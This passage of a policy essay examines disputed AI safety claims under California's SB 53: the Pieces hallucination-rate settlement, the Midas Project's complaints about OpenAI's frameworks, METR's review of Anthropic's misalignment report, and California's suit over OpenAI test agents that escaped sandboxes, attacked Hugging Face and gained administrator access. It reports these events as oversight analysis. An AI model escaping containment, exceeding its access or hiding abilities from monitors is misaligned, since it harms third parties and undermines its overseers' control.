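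The protections also don't cover someone who goes to a journalist, and SB 53, unlike the False Claims Act, offers no reward. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. A false claim could therefore still be on the company's website a year after an employee safely reported it.

### A law that missed its first big incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

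In August, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information.

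SB 53 appears to have come through that session unchanged. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state also adopted two bills on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations. The framework partly revives an idea that legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

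The ban on misleading statements is separate from the rule on reporting incidents and covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing one. A company could therefore break the law by misdescribing its safeguards even if it had no duty to report an escape.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The earliest case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, implying that the product almost never invented something serious about a patient.

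The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. His office can demand a company's records under the state's consumer protection law, so it had much better access than a hospital comparing a few summaries with patients' charts. But the published settlement didn't give a corrected error rate, so outsiders still can't tell how far off the figures were.

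A claim this strong needs a lot of evidence. If a company checked n summaries and found no severe errors, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000 only if

0.99999^n ≤ 0.05

which takes about 300,000 summaries. Someone also has to decide whether each error is severe, and a company can lower its rate by calling fewer errors severe. A hospital could hardly detect an exaggeration. If the true rate were ten times worse than advertised, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would still have about a 90% chance of finding no severe errors.

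Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately. It settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, if it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the product's performance and keep its advertising consistent with the findings. It must also tell customers about known limits and potentially harmful uses.

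These terms are sensible because they address the missing definition that made the figure so hard to challenge. But the settlement did not establish that the figure was false, and other companies could conclude that the only consequence of publishing a doubtful number is having to promise to explain the next one.

### The Midas Project compares OpenAI's documents

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required these safeguards for models capable enough to facilitate significant cyber harm, and OpenAI was in effect treating GPT-5.3-Codex as one. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or hiding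 its abilities.

The group needed no special access, because both the framework and the model's system card were public. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that had both high cyber capability and the ability to work alone over long periods. It also said its tests and experts had not found the second ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

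Anyone can read the framework and judge whether OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable, but the company's second point depends on tests that outsiders can't easily repeat. OpenAI itself had only indirect measures of long-range autonomy. A company that writes an ambiguous rule and then interprets it has an advantage in a dispute over it. Still, a reader who finds a safeguard missing needs to check the condition attached to the company's promise before concluding that the company broke it.

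The Midas Project's next allegation was simpler. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes it, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for four dangers:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
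- loss of control

For each of four dangers, OpenAI would assign a model a risk tier from one to three, and the tier would determine which safeguards the model needed. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections for the four dangers.

The Midas Project published its analysis that September. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow the rules they choose. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices aligned with legal requirements.

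OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber capability "critical", the highest level in that policy. The company could plausibly argue that it had assessed cyber risk and only reported the result on a different scale. This argument is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk.

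The system cards don't show whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or did them and withheld the results. Either could violate SB 53, the first because OpenAI would not have followed its framework, and the second because the law required it to publish a summary of the assessments with each new model. OpenAI's best reply is probably that the Preparedness results were the summary, and a court would have to decide whether they covered enough.

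The possible penalty is also unclear because the Act has no rule for counting violations. If each of the three releases were one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, with four dangers per release, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. Neither sum would matter much to OpenAI, but an official finding that it had ignored its own safety policy might.

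The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case over either allegation. OpenAI could add the tiers to later system cards, or remove them from the framework and publish a justification. Removing them would make its documents consistent but wouldn't disclose how likely its models are to escape control.

### METR reviews evidence the public could not see

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend, was low.

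METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the low risk matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to do it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

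0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If a new model is equally likely to try and faces the same safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being able to succeed, the risk rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high. A reader who thought training and monitoring kept the risk low might expect the rating to hold for the next model, while someone who accepted METR's explanation would want a new assessment first.

METR could judge the monitoring better than other outsiders because it had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who read the public version carefully would have been too optimistic.

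Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since descriptions of how models get past monitoring could help someone misuse the models. Under SB 53, developers may redact required documents for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. But readers who see only a description such as "examples of monitoring failures" may not realize that the examples would have changed their minds.

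METR published its conclusion about the withheld evidence without the evidence itself, which is close to the contract term suggested earlier for evaluators. This approach works only if readers trust the reviewer, and METR depended on the developer to show it the material.

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but challenged how strongly the evidence supported it, so Anthropic had no false conclusion to retract. A bounty that paid only for proving a statement false would have paid METR nothing, even though the review gave readers good reason to rely less on the report.

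### California sues over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI allegedly said it had robust monitoring and secure test environments, or "sandboxes", strong enough to stop a model from getting out and doing damage.

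The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The first outsider to find evidence against OpenAI's assurances was therefore the victim, Hugging Face, which could see what had happened on its own systems. An ordinary ChatGPT user couldn't have found this evidence, because OpenAI removes some safeguards from the models it tests internally and the public can't use those models.

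OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. KQED reported that the company had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub. In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

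California says that during its investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems. It says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and supplied mostly public information and redacted messages.

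OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes within days of OpenAI. Those disclosures may make the suit seem unfair to OpenAI, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

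#### The laws in the suit

The state sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint's heading doesn't mention SB 53, and the state didn't need that law to sue. But a violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because a court can treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition.

The Unfair Competition Law is in some ways better suited to a dispute about misleading statements. California courts ask whether members of the public were likely to be deceived. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or that the company meant to mislead. The law has no general exemption for good faith and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. Penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but a widely published statement can involve many violations, depending on how the court counts them.

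In its nuisance claim, California asks the court to order OpenAI to stop exposing the public to unsafe tests. The state could win that order even if every statement OpenAI made was accurate, so a victory might not settle whether the statements were accurate.

Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that the company had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). The accusation is similar to California's, but Florida's suit concerns a public product and dangers such as self-harm, while California's concerns tests that no user could see.

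#### What the state still has to prove

Everything in the complaint is an allegation, and the court hasn't ruled on it. OpenAI's reported admissions are better evidence than the state's conclusions about the company's culture, but the full context of those admissions isn't public.

The outcome may depend largely on exactly what OpenAI promised. If it wrote that it tested models in sandboxes and monitored them, it could argue that the statement was true because the sandboxes and monitoring existed, even though they sometimes failed. If it implied that the sandboxes were secure enough to hold the models, more than 80 failures would be strong evidence against that claim. The court might also dismiss words such as "robust" as too vague, as the judge in the SolarWinds case did with much of that company's publicity.

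The number of failures is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Eighty containment failures would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but 0.0008% in ten million, though each escape could still be dangerous even at the lower rate. OpenAI and the state may also disagree about what counts as losing control. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is much less alarming than one that attacks another company.

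Dates will probably matter as well. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the signs and the company kept telling the public that its tests were under control, the later statements were hard to justify. If staff missed the signs, the company may have believed what it said, although its claim of constant oversight would look worse.

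### Who could have discovered each gap

| Disputed claim | Kind of claim | How the gap came to light | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces: fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | Evaluation | State investigation | Settlement without an admission |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards for models with high cyber capability | Conduct | Comparison of framework and system card | No known enforcement |
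| OpenAI: a risk tier for each of four dangers | Conduct | Comparison of framework and three system cards | No known enforcement |
| Anthropic: low risk from misalignment | Evaluation, with conduct claims about monitoring | Review that included withheld examples | Reviewer agreed with the rating but criticised the evidence |
| OpenAI: contained and supervised testing | Conduct | The victim, then OpenAI's disclosures and the state's investigation | Lawsuit pending |

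None of the five disputes is mainly about a product claim that someone with an ordinary account could refute, but existing bounties and safe harbours are mostly for people who test products. A better bug bounty might not have brought any of these disputes to light sooner, except perhaps by encouraging someone to check Pieces' summaries.

Two of the three conduct claims could be checked using only public documents. SB 53 makes such checks more useful because a large developer now has to publish a framework and report against it. The Midas Project raised its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex within days of the model's release. But a missing risk tier can still go unnoticed. About three months passed between the first system card without tiers and the public allegation.

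Comparing documents works when a company promises to publish something, but it would have been useless for checking OpenAI's claims about containment, because detailed, consistent documents could describe a sandbox that agents had already escaped. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, but these are confidential. Before July, only people inside OpenAI could have compared its public assurances with its test records.

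The Pieces and Anthropic cases fall between these extremes. Outsiders could see that the evidence for the figure or the rating was thin, but only someone with records could judge how misleading it was. METR had access because the developer agreed to a review, while Texas could compel a company to cooperate. Government power seems more dependable when a company has something to hide, though judging by California's complaint, a company can resist a subpoena for weeks.

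### How common false claims are

These cases can't show how often AI developers make false safety claims. Suppose developers publish 2,000 checkable claims a year and five false ones become public. The share of false claims is 0.25% if every false claim becomes public, but 12.5% (250 claims) if only one in 50 does. None of the five actual disputes has established that a claim was false, since METR agreed with Anthropic's rating and nobody has ruled on the others.

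Three of the five cases concern OpenAI, but that doesn't prove it is less honest than its competitors. It is one of the most closely watched AI companies, and the Midas Project has followed it for years. It also wrote a framework specific enough for readers to notice that something was missing. The figure of more than 80 losses of control exists because California questioned OpenAI, and nobody has published a comparable count for other developers.

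The sample is also skewed because some gaps take more access to find than others. Missing sections in public documents are easy to find, so they are probably overrepresented among publicised cases. False statements about internal reviews may be rare, or employees may not be reporting them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual anonymised information about the reports covered employees make under SB 53, which could give some idea of how many come forward but won't show how many decided not to.

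A random sample would be more informative. An auditor with access to several developers' records could pick 100 specific safety claims at random and check each one. If five were false, the overall share of false claims would probably be between about 2% and 11%. If none were, it would probably be below about 3%. The auditor would have to include dull claims that nobody had complained about, and separately count those it couldn't verify.
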